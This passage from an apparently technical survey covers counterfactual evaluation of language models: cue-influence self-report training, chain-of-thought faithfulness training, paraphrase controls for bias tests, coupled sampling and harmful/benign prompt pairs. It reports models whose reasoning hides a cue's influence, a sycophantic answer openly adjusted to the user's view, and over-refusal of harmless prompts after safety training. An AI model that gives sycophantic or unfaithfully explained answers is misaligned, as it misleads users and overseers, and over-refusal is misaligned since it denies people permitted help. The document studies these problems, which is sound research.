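The researchers then trained two models to answer Yes or No to claims about their own behaviour, using 36,824 examples for Qwen3-8B and 40,368 for Qwen3.5-397B. Neither training set was designed around planted cues, so cues were a good test of whether the skill generalised. In the table, "mattered" means that removing the cue would have changed the answer. The moral dilemmas included the user's opinion, and the exam questions included cues such as a professor's supposed view.

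| Who predicts | Dilemmas: says Yes when cue mattered | Dilemmas: says Yes when it didn't | Exam questions: says Yes when cue mattered | Exam questions: says Yes when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
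| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

Before training, the small model answered Yes to almost everything and the large one answered No, so on the dilemmas neither could distinguish cases where the cue had changed its answer from cases where it had not. Training helped both models, but unevenly. The small model still answered Yes on more than half of the exam questions where the cue had made no difference, and the large model still answered No on most of the dilemmas where the cue had changed its answer.

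The training seems to have taught the models facts about how a particular model behaves, rather than how to introspect. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about themselves and also on claims about each other, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Earlier work with the same two models did find an advantage for self-prediction in the narrower setting of planted cues, so whether models can learn to introspect remains an open question.

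A Yes or No answer about a proposed edit has little practical use, because anyone who can propose the edit can also run it. An open-ended explanation would be more useful, since it might name a cause that nobody had thought of. The researchers trained the models to write such explanations. These helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

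A model's visible reasoning can mislead in the same way. When Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list. Its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in 4 of 30 responses.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

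*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (February 2026) describes a way to train the reasoning itself. The model answers a question that contains a cue. A second model, the simulator, reads the question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts what the first model would say without the cue. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right. Otherwise, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, stopping when the simulator predicts correctly or after ten attempts.

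Training then raises the probability of the faithful version and lowers that of the unfaithful one. Apart from a small constant that keeps the logarithm stable, the loss is

$$-R \log \pi_\theta(r^+, y^+ \mid w(x)) \;-\; 0.4\, R \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(r^-, y^- \mid w(x))\big)$$

Here $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the faithful and unfaithful reasoning, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the answers that follow them. The weight $R$ depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with seeing the answer alone. The training data also include clean prompts with the model's own responses, to keep its answers to those prompts from drifting.

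Unlike consistency training, this method lets the model keep answering B on the wrapped oil question, as long as its reasoning shows why. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and says she thinks it wasn't. After training, gpt-oss-120b reasons that it was wrong, then writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answers no. The answer is still sycophantic, but anyone reading the reasoning can now see that.

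Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a reader can detect a cue's influence. If cues change 16% of answers, a reader who always says "no influence" is right 84% of the time. The researchers therefore used the geometric mean of the shares of influenced and uninfluenced answers that the reader identifies correctly, which is zero for a reader who always says "no influence". On four datasets, training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by between 31 and 48 points. On one of them, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influenced answers identified rose from 12% to 87%, with fewer than 3% false alarms.

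Part of this improvement comes from teaching the model to mention a familiar kind of influence. The improvement carried over to cues left out of training, but much less to cues against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one.

The method also helped little with more general edits, such as replacing "most" with "least" in a question. The simulator's accuracy rose by about two points, and on two of the four datasets the gain came from more predictable answers rather than more informative reasoning. Training on either cues or general edits did not help with the other.

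Removing one factor at a time can also miss an influence. Suppose the oil question comes with a user's remark and a fake answer key, both favouring B, and either would be enough to sway the model. Deleting just one of them leaves the answer unchanged, so a model trained on those two experiments would learn to deny that either had influenced it. The influence would show up only if both were removed.

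## How much of the difference between two answers is due to the intended change?

A model may change its answer after an edit for reasons unrelated to the intended change. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, excluding any where gender mattered clinically. A model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When the researchers instead reworded a sentence in each original question without changing the patient's gender, the model changed its answer on 14.1%.

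The gap is about 7 questions (137 compared with 130), which chance could easily produce, so the 14.9% is poor evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender. A 70-billion-parameter model changed fewer answers, 7.4% after gender swaps and 6.0% after rewording. That difference was small but statistically significant, although the paper's abstract mentions only the smaller model.

### Why an edit is a compound treatment

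The remark "I think the answer is B" states the user's belief, but it also makes the prompt six words longer and repeats the letter B shortly before the model chooses a letter. The added length or the repeated letter could change the answer even if the user's opinion had no influence.

*Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011) extends the potential-outcomes framework to treatments that can be carried out in many ways, with "prevention of obesity" as the example. A diet and an operation might both prevent obesity but affect a patient's health differently. The instruction "change the patient's gender" can also be carried out in several ways. An evaluator could replace the pronouns, change the patient's name or add the line "patient gender: female", and each version changes the wording, length and word frequency differently.

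The effect of gender has a single value only if all these versions lead to the same answer. Epidemiologists call this requirement treatment variation irrelevance. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* notes that it is another name for the consistency condition on potential outcomes. The evaluator knows which words changed, but not which consequence of the change affected the model.

Even a one-word edit can bring an unintended change. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, inserted the names of racial groups into sentences such as a plain description of a cartoonist's job and had models classify the sentiment. Across three sets of sentences and many models, the models tended to misclassify positive or neutral sentences as negative unusually often when the sentences mentioned White people.

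Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that this happens because writers in the training text often mention race when describing people who are not White and omit it when describing people who are. "White cartoonist" is therefore an unusual phrase, so replacing "Black" with "White" changes both the race and how unusual it is to mention it. They have not proved this explanation, but it shows how an edit that looks minimal may change more than intended for the model.

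### Comparing the edit with a paraphrase

Yang and colleagues use paraphrases to estimate how much the model reacts to changes in wording alone. For each original prompt $p_i$, they make a targeted edit $p_i'$ and a paraphrase $p_i''$ that should leave the meaning unchanged. Let $d$ measure how far apart the model's answers to two prompts are. The excess effect of the targeted edit is

$$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p_i') - d(p_i, p_i'')$$

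They then use a paired $t$-test to check whether the average $\Delta_i$ is greater than zero. Pairing helps because some prompts are easier to disturb than others.

The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the targeted edit. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of the tokens in a set of patient messages, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed its advice about managing the problem at home for 6% of patients, and paraphrasing 60% raised that to 14%. The comparison would therefore understate the effect of the targeted edit if the paraphrase changed much more text, or overstate it if the paraphrase changed much less.

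The researchers had GPT-5.2 rewrite each prompt up to 50 times, with feedback on how many tokens it had changed, to get a paraphrase that changed as much text as the intended edit. One message came from a 28-year-old woman whose arms hurt when she sneezed. Swapping her gender changed one of the message's 58 tokens. The matching paraphrase also changed one, turning a "somewhat intense" ache into a "fairly intense" one.

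### Measuring shifts that do not change the answer

The simplest choice for $d$ is whether the answer flipped. But if the model's probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, its most likely answer is still "yes", so no flip occurs. Yang and colleagues compare the probabilities themselves, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence and a symmetrical version of it, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$, the latter is

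$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The shift in probability from 0.95 to 0.85 gives a divergence of about 0.02. The test will detect even this small a difference if a targeted edit produces it on most prompts and paraphrases do not.

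Yang and colleagues checked this with simulations that added shifts of known size to real model outputs. The two divergences detected moderate effects reliably, but the flip rate often detected them only slightly more often than it gave false alarms. The gap was widest when a model gave nearly everyone the same answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recommended tests, referrals or other medical resources for 99 of 100 patients, so even a real change in its probabilities rarely changed a recommendation.

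Divergences have limits too. They require the model's probabilities, which some companies do not provide, and comparing next-token probabilities is of little use for essays. They also measure how much an answer changed but not in which direction.

### The MedPerturb results

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset for studying how irrelevant details affect medical advice. A language model edited patient messages and case summaries. Some edits swapped the patient's gender or removed it. Others made the patient sound uncertain or added "colorful" language such as "wow" and "really". Four language models and 36 medical students then answered three questions about each case: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should see a doctor, and whether they needed tests or other resources.

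Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that the models were more sensitive to these edits than the human readers were. They measured stability by mutual information, which is how much the answer before the edit reveals about the answer after it, and the human readers scored higher.

Mutual information has a serious weakness here. A respondent whose answers never change after the edit gets the highest possible score, 1 bit, if they answer "yes" for half the patients, but 0 if they answer "yes" for all of them. The models in the study almost always recommended resources and almost never recommended managing at home. Gourabathina and colleagues chose mutual information because of these lopsided rates, but such rates also lower the score, so part of the gap between models and people may not reflect sensitivity.

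Yang and colleagues repeated the model half of the experiment with 100 cases and two Llama 3.1 models. They tested four edits, three questions and five measures of change on each model, for 120 tests in total. Because so many tests will produce some false alarms, they required a $p$-value below about 0.004 instead of the usual 0.05.

Only five tests passed, all of them for the effect of colorful language on the 8-billion-parameter model. Colorful language changed that model's advice about managing at home 17 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. Neither swapping nor removing gender had a significant effect on either model.

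The result for colorful language needs some caution, because those edits were often so extensive that GPT-5.2 could not write paraphrases that changed the text as much. One edit made a message several times longer. Paraphrases that changed too little would make the targeted edit look stronger, though half of them came within 3% of their target. The gender edits were much easier to match, and 98% of their paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the target.

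Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler control, adding the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." Compared with this control, both uncertain and colorful language had large effects. Much of the difference is probably because the added sentence changes far less text than either edit. The gender edits still showed no significant effect.

These results weaken the claim that the models responded to gender in particular. They do not settle whether models are less stable than people, because nobody gave the paraphrases to the medical students.

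### Two controls and a real effect

A test that finds almost no effect might be too insensitive to detect one. Yang and colleagues therefore swapped the patient's gender and asked the models, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model changed its answer in 87% of cases and the larger one in 96%, far more often than after paraphrasing. They also raised the patient's age by one year and asked the same question. On the smaller model, four of the five measures found no significant difference from paraphrasing, and the fifth was barely significant ($p = 0.046$).

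Detecting an answer that ought to reverse is easy. Professional biographies gave the method a harder test. The researchers took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, and asked two Qwen3 models to identify the profession. They recorded the log-odds of "professor", $y = \ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, and fitted

$$y_i^{\text{swapped}} - y_i^{\text{paraphrased}} = \beta\, d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

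where $d_i$ is +1 if the swap made the person female and −1 if it made them male, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Because of the sign of $d_i$, random disturbances tend to cancel, while a consistent preference remains in $\beta$.

The estimate was about −0.5 for both models. If a model gave the two professions equal probability, making the person female would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to about 38%. The models usually gave one profession a much higher probability than the other, so swapping gender changed the answer less than one percentage point more often than paraphrasing did. An evaluator who looked only at changed answers might have called these models unbiased. The same shift would change more answers for biographies that gave weaker clues about the person's job.

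### DiscrimEval and the direction of an effect

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) introduced DiscrimEval, a set of hypothetical decisions about people, in areas such as housing and finance, in which an evaluator can change the person's age, race or gender. The paper reported both positive and negative discrimination by Anthropic's Claude 2.0 in some settings. Careful changes to the prompt greatly reduced both.

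Yang and colleagues ran 70 of the scenarios on the two Llama 3.1 models. They compared 14 altered profiles with that of a white, 60-year-old man, and paraphrased each scenario to match the size of each alteration. The table shows the average change in the log-odds of a "yes" decision.

| What changes in the profile | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Profiles with a larger effect than paraphrasing |
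|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | +0.20 | +0.51 | 0 of 2 |
| Race | +0.20 | +0.84 | 0 of 4 |
| Age | −0.04 | −0.24 | 0 of 8 |

Some raw effects were large. Describing the person as Black raised the larger model's log-odds by 1.00, enough to move a probability from 50% to 73%. The pattern resembled the one reported for Claude 2.0, but no profile had a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing on any measure. Yang and colleagues point out that this does not contradict the 2023 finding, because they tested different models.

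The DiscrimEval results also call for caution because the tests measured how much the model's answers changed, while discrimination depends on the direction of the change. Suppose that changing an applicant's race flips 15 of 100 decisions, all from "no" to "yes", while paraphrasing flips 8 one way and 7 the other. The flip rates are equal, but changing race gives one group 15 extra approvals, while paraphrasing changes the total by only one.

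The researchers did not use the regression from the biography experiment because it fits less naturally with many profiles and one reference. They could still have compared each profile's average signed shift with that of its paraphrases. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the Llama models favour some groups.

A signed test would also need the paraphrase control, because paraphrases can push answers consistently in one direction. Yang and colleagues found this when they repeated Q-Pain, a study of racial bias in decisions about pain treatment, on the 2019 model GPT-2 Large. Changing the patient's race or gender significantly shifted the average probability of refusing treatment in 5 of 28 comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 18. When they used regression to compare the effects of race and paraphrasing in GPT-2 and two newer models, they found no significant bias against Black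 or Asian patients.

### Objections to the paraphrase baseline

A paraphrase may change the meaning. "Fairly intense" could suggest a worse pain than "somewhat intense", and a doctor might reasonably respond to the difference. If so, part of the paraphrase's effect is a sensible reaction to new information, which inflates the baseline that the targeted edit has to exceed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no rewording of a medical case is certain to preserve its meaning.

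Matching the number of tokens does not guarantee a fair comparison. Changing "28F" to "28M" and changing "somewhat" to "fairly" are both one-token edits, but they may disrupt a model's answer to different degrees. A paraphrase of ordinary words would also not reproduce the oddness of "White cartoonist". A closer control for that phrase might name another attribute that writers usually leave unstated.

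The samples are small as well. With 100 medical cases, each patient accounts for one percentage point, and the DiscrimEval tests had only 70 scenarios each. Several altered profiles in those tests had $p$-values between 0.007 and 0.05, too high to pass the corrected threshold but low enough that a larger study might find an effect.

A null result in these tests means that the researchers could not distinguish the effect of the edit from that of a paraphrase, not that the edit had no effect. If swapping gender changes 5% of a model's answers and paraphrasing changes 10%, the result will be null, even though some patients would get different advice because of their gender.

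Even when a gender swap and a paraphrase change the model's answers equally, the model may be unfit for use. A patient has good reason to complain if a diagnosis depends on an irrelevant word, whether that word is "she" or "fairly". The paraphrase baseline helps identify the cause of the instability, which affects how a developer should fix it. If the model reacts to almost any edit, training on gender-swapped pairs alone would be a narrow fix.

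### Sampling noise is a separate problem

Answers to an unchanged prompt also vary. Yang and colleagues measured this by sampling ten answers to each original and edited prompt in the MedPerturb experiment. They then shuffled the answers between the two prompts many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

Four edits, three questions and two models gave 24 combinations to test. In 14, the edit had a larger effect than sampling noise could explain, but in 12 of those 14 the effect was not significantly larger than that of paraphrasing. For example, making a patient sound uncertain affected the answers to all three questions on both models, but no more than a matched paraphrase did.

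Some of that drop from 14 to 2 may come from differences between the tests, because the sampling test compared sets of ten answers, while the paraphrase test used other measures and a stricter standard. Still, the two controls address different problems. Taking more samples gives a more precise estimate of how often a model gives each answer to each prompt, but it cannot show which part of an edit caused the rates to differ.

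### Reusing the same random draws

Sampling noise can also be reduced by making the random draws the same for both prompts. This is called coupled sampling, and it usually relies on a procedure known as the Gumbel-max trick. For every possible next token $v$, the program draws a random number $u_v$ from a Gumbel distribution, adds it to the log-probability of the token, and picks the token with the highest total:

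$$y_t = \arg\max_v \big[\log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + u_v\big]$$

This picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. All the randomness is now in the numbers $u_v$, which the program can save and reuse with another prompt.

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.6 on the clean oil question and 0.5 on the wrapped one, with B as the only other option. If the draws on both questions are 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B, the clean totals are about −0.21 for A and −0.32 for B, so the model picks A. The wrapped totals are about −0.39 for A and −0.09 for B, so it picks B. Because the draws are the same, the change in probabilities caused the switch.

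With separate draws, the two answers would disagree half the time, mostly by chance. With shared draws, they disagree only 10% of the time, which is exactly the difference between the two probabilities. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, used shared draws to compare different models on the same prompt, and the same algebra applies to one model on two prompts. If $R$ and $R'$ are the scores of the two answers, then

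$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{separate}}(R - R') = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{shared}}(R - R') + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{shared}}(R, R')$$

If we score A as 1 and B as 0, the variance in the oil example falls from 0.49 to 0.09. An evaluator could therefore estimate the effect of the remark just as precisely with less than a fifth as many samples. Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples in their experiments. Sharing draws does not change the probability of any answer to either prompt on its own, so the expected difference between the scores stays the same.

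### Asking what one particular response would have been

A coupled rerun also estimates what a given response would have been if only the intended change had occurred, whereas an ordinary rerun shows what the model tends to say after that change. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024), Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues saved the random draws behind a response, changed a word in it, and regenerated the rest with the same draws. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the idea to student writing by changing the target score in the prompt and replaying the draws, which keeps the new text similar to the original.

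If nobody saved the random draws used to generate a text, an evaluator can infer a plausible set from the text itself. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) used this method to study changes to the model and found that interventions meant to be precise had side effects. For instance, some interventions aimed at gender also altered unrelated text.

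The results depend partly on the choice of sampling method. Ravfogel and colleagues explain that two methods can give every response the same probability but produce different counterfactual versions of a particular response. The evaluator cannot tell from the probabilities alone which method is right, and so has to choose one and defend the choice.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that replaying the draws from an observed response always raises the probability of the token that the model originally chose. Suppose a model picks B in 70% of wrapped runs and 10% of clean ones. If a developer takes a wrapped response that chose B and replays its draws on the clean prompt, the new response will choose B about 14% of the time instead of 10%. An ordinary clean sample would therefore be a slightly better training reference.

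### Why coupling does not replace the paraphrase control

When two responses are generated with the same random draws, any difference between them comes from the whole edit, including its wording and length. In one experiment, Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island and loses everything she loves. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and generated the rest again. With new draws, the story diverged after a few words. With the original draws, it stayed the same for longer, but Maeve wished for her lost love to return, and the story ended happily.

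Coupling had removed the sampling noise, but the model was still sensitive to small changes in the text. Removing the word "trusty" from the description of the ship also changed the story, so Maeve's better luck is not good evidence that the model favors women with that name.

The same problem affects a more serious use of the method. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct invent census records, then changed each person's sex and regenerated the later details with the same random draws. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men. The consistent direction suggests that these changes were more than random reactions to an edit. But the Q-Pain results show that rewording can also shift answers in a consistent direction, and the experiment had no matched paraphrases to test for this. An evaluator could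 use the same draws for the original record, the altered record and a paraphrase. This would control for both sampling randomness and rewording, provided that all three prompts still made the same request.

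## What can a benign counterpart show about the right answer to a harmful prompt?

A benign counterpart to a harmful prompt is a different question, whereas the oil question stays the same when "I think the answer is B" is deleted. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) pairs a prompt about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, with one about how to kill a person. Only a few words differ, but the first should be answered with a short command and the second with a refusal.

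A clean-prompt reference depends on cue irrelevance, the assumption that a good response stays the same when the cue is added. For a harmful prompt $x$ and its benign counterpart $b(x)$, the matching assumption would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi^*(y \mid b(x))$$

People who write pairs of harmful and benign prompts make sure that the two have different right answers, because they want a model to refuse the harmful prompt and answer the benign one. The response to the benign prompt therefore can't serve as the target for the harmful one, however good it is. Developers have instead used it as the target for the benign prompt itself, to reduce over-refusal.

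### How researchers build the pairs

To build XSTest, Röttger and colleagues first wrote 250 safe questions by hand, 25 for each of ten ways a safe question can resemble an unsafe one, such as using words with two meanings, figures of speech or historical events. They then edited these as little as possible to produce 200 clearly unsafe contrasts. XSTest specifies no ideal answers. Any direct attempt to answer a safe question passes, even an inaccurate one, so the test measures only refusal.

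*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the process in the other direction, turning harmful prompts into benign ones. An open model with few safety restrictions wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, then rewrote each one as five prompts that looked harmful but weren't. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe, and 80,000 passed. In a separate check, the vote passed 16% of the prompts that experts had labelled toxic. Cui and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the rewrites had been toxic, about 1.8% of those that passed would be toxic. In the full set, that would be about 1,400 prompts that a model should refuse.

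In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) used counterparts for a different purpose, to measure what models are able to do. They wrote 110 harmful tasks for agents, which are models that use tools such as web search and email, and rewrote each as a harmless task on the same topic. A refusal doesn't show whether a model could have done the harmful task, so the harmless version measures its skill at the same kind of work.

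In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted to teach a model to refuse political manipulation while still answering factual questions about the same subject. For each topic, they generated one prompt for factual, historical or explanatory information and another for persuasion, propaganda or something similar. They call these boundary pairs because the two prompts fall on either side of the line between what the model should answer and refuse.

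| Collection | Harmful request | Benign counterpart | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Kill a person | Kill a Python process | The subject, from violence to computing |
| OR-Bench | Kill a person | Make a prop knife for a play | The subject, the task and most of the wording |
| AgentHarm | Order a fake passport | Report a lost passport | The websites and some of the steps |
| Boundary pairs | Argue that a border force enforced refugee policy maliciously | Explain the border force's role in that policy | The task, from explanation to persuasion |

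Boundary pairs control the topic best, but even their prompts can differ in unintended ways. In one pair, the benign prompt asks how a 2019 military coup affected Pakistan's democratic institutions. Pakistan had no coup in 2019, so a good response would correct the user. The harmful prompt, which asks for an argument that the army should be disbanded, contains no such mistake. An evaluator who checks only for refusals would accept a response that described the nonexistent coup in detail.

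That example also shows how much the meaning of "harmful" depends on the developer's policy. Many people would consider an argument for disbanding an army ordinary political speech. López-Ávila and colleagues say that there is no objectively correct line between harmful persuasion and legitimate political information, and that where to draw it is a choice for each deployment.

### Choosing a target for the benign prompt

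A benign prompt needs its own target response. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) took these targets from the model they were about to train. They used WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, which are worded like jailbreaks. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, and the WildGuard classifier identified the refusals. If the model answered at least once, the researchers picked one of those answers at random as the target.

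This target requires no comparison between prompts, because it is a response to the same prompt the model will train on. But the filter checks only whether the model answered, not how well.

The filter also drops some of the prompts where training would help most. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 17.5% of the time on these prompts. If every prompt had been equally likely to be refused, the model would have refused all four times on about 0.1% of them (0.175⁴), but the filter dropped about 9%. The refusals were therefore concentrated on certain prompts, which the filter removed from the training set.

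López-Ávila and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from its pre-training-run next-token probabilities on benign prompts. For harmful prompts, they sampled refusals with an instruction to refuse, then trained the model on those refusals without the instruction, as in context distillation. In one build, a single attempt produced no acceptable refusal for 19.88% of the harmful prompts. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced this to 0.20%.

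In both studies, the target for a harmful prompt came from the model's responses to harmful prompts, and neither group tried to derive it from the response to a benign one.

### What the training did

The over-refusal that Irpan and colleagues saw after jailbreak training also appears after ordinary safety training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three small models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. Refusals of toxic prompts and of harmless lookalikes rose together. By the end, two of the models refused more than 90% of toxic prompts, but also more than 20% of the lookalikes.

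Their explanation is that a training update on one prompt changes the response to another in proportion to how similarly the two prompts affect the model's parameters. They found that this similarity stayed high between toxic prompts and their benign lookalikes throughout training, so they added an earlier training stage that makes the model's internal representations of the two kinds of prompt more distinct. They report less over-refusal with little loss of safety. However, that stage used XSTest's 250 safe prompts, which also form one of their five over-refusal tests, so the XSTest result can't show that the improvement extends to new prompts.

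The same pattern appears across finished models. Cui and colleagues tested 32 of them and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between how often a model refuses toxic prompts and how often it refuses harmless ones. The harmless prompts were ones that several large models had already refused, so the models refused them much more often than they would refuse harmless prompts in ordinary use.

Gupta and colleagues measured how much benign examples help. They trained two Llama models on harmful jailbreak prompts alone, then on the same prompts alternating with an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. The ranges in the table cover two ways of selecting the harmful prompts and, in the fourth column, two test sets.

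| Model | Training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | Jailbreak-like harmless prompts refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 11.5% | 20–22% | 4.5% |
| | Harmful only | 2.1–3.1% | 74–84% | 32–36% |
| | Harmful and benign | 5.1–7.9% | 30–51% | 14–17% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 20.1% | 14–22% | 5.1% |
| | Harmful only | 0.9–1.1% | 90–94% | 44–55% |
| | Harmful and benign | 3.4–6.8% | 52–72% | 14–19% |

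Adding benign prompts undid much of the over-refusal, but both models still refused more harmless prompts than they had before training. As a control, the researchers trained copies of the models on the same number of plain harmless prompts. This raised refusals of jailbreak-like harmless prompts by at most 10 percentage points, so most of the increase came from the harmful examples. The results support adding benign prompts of the right general kind, but they don't show whether close matching helps further, because the researchers didn't match the harmful and benign prompts to each other.

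López-Ávila and colleagues did use matched prompts. They first showed that training a model to refuse harmful prompts can make it refuse safe ones too. Training Qwen3-8B on refusals of harmful political prompts raised its refusal rate on such prompts from 9.47% to 84.75%. It also raised the refusal rate on XSTest's safe questions from 2% to 74%, although few of those questions are about politics.

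In a separate run, they added 4,986 benign prompts from boundary pairs. On 1,539 new pairs, refusals of the benign prompts fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, and refusals of the harmful prompts fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. The model wrongly refused 443 fewer benign prompts but failed to refuse 64 more harmful ones. Whether that is an improvement overall depends on how much damage the extra 64 responses could do.

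The benefit on benign prompts is much too large to come from random variation in training. Changing the random seed for three other training mixtures moved refusals by at most 6.5 points on benign prompts and 3.1 points on harmful ones. The loss of about four points on harmful prompts is only slightly larger than the 3.1-point variation, but similar losses appeared in later comparisons on Qwen3-8B and a second model.

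In one of those later comparisons, benign prompts from boundary pairs cut Qwen3-8B's refusals near the political boundary from 53.0% to 4.6%, but its refusals on XSTest stayed at 13.2%. The model had learned to separate questions about politics from requests for propaganda, but its handling of alarming words elsewhere did not improve. The WildGuard classifier filtered the refusals used in training and also scored the political tests, so any systematic error in it could affect both the training data and the scores.

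### Why the difference between responses mixes several effects

These experiments concern whether a model responds to a prompt or refuses it. There is a four-premise argument against two further uses of a pair: treating the difference between the two responses as the effect of harmfulness, and inferring the harmful prompt's ideal answer from the benign response.

1. What a prompt asks for determines whether it is harmful.
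2. What a prompt asks for also determines what a good response contains.
3. Topic, difficulty and vocabulary vary with what a prompt asks for, and each can change a model's response.
4. For some harmful requests, no harmless prompt asks for the same thing.

Together, the first three premises mean that content confounds the comparison. Let $H$ be 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one, let $C$ be the content of the request, and let $Y$ be some score for the response, such as its length or whether it is a refusal. If content settles whether a prompt is harmful, then knowing $H$ adds nothing once we know $C$, and

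$$E[Y \mid H=1] - E[Y \mid H=0] = \sum_c E[Y \mid C=c]\,\big(P(c \mid H=1) - P(c \mid H=0)\big)$$

The right side compares the responses to two collections of requests. It has no separate term for harmfulness, so every difference between the collections contributes to the result.

The premise about vocabulary has good experimental support. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, in this case to tell malicious prompts from benign ones. The probes were at least 98% accurate on prompts from the collections used to train them. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts while keeping their grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread".

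The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless rewrites correctly and labelled the rest malicious. When GPT-4o changed the phrasing of the rewrites too, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The probes had apparently learned how people phrase harmful requests in these collections. A much simpler classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on the original prompts, usually scoring above 95%. These results show that harmful and benign prompts in widely used collections differ in many ways besides harm. They don't prove that language models decide what to refuse in the same way, since the probes are separate classifiers.

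The premise that content determines harmfulness is questionable. Cui and colleagues cite a prompt in which a shop owner asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A thief might want some of the same facts, so the harm depends on who is asking and why. If "content" means only the facts requested, harmful and harmless prompts can have the same content, and a fair comparison is at least possible. If it also includes the stated purpose, the premise holds, but the two requests no longer have the same content.

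This is a general problem with text. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) uses the example of a polite or rude tone. The text determines the tone, so once an analyst holds all of the text fixed, the probability of a polite tone is either 0 or 1. This violates overlap, which requires that both tones be possible for the same text. Similarly, a request for working bomb instructions is harmful because of what it asks for, so any request with that content is harmful with probability 1, and removing the content turns it into a different request.

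A larger dataset might include harmless questions about shoplifting that a smaller one lacks, but it wouldn't include a harmless request for the same bomb-making instructions, because no such request exists. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) points out that data cannot identify an effect when the process that generates them violates overlap.

It's also unclear what "the same request, but harmless" would mean. A developer could turn a question about making a bomb into one about baking bread, demolishing a chimney or the history of explosives. Good answers to these three questions would have almost nothing in common, and the harmful prompt doesn't determine which one is the right comparison.

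### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests a model on three sets of prompts. The figures are invented.

| Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|
| Harmful | 90% |
| Benign, with the same alarming vocabulary | 40% |
| Benign, general | 10% |

If the developer compares harmful prompts only with general benign ones, the gap is 80 percentage points. It would be tempting to conclude that the model recognises harm and reacts to it strongly. But the model also refuses 40% of harmless prompts that contain words like "kill" and "explode", which is 30 points more than for general prompts. The 80 points therefore split into 30 that go with the vocabulary and 50 that remain:

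$$90 - 10 = (40 - 10) + (90 - 40) = 30 + 50$$

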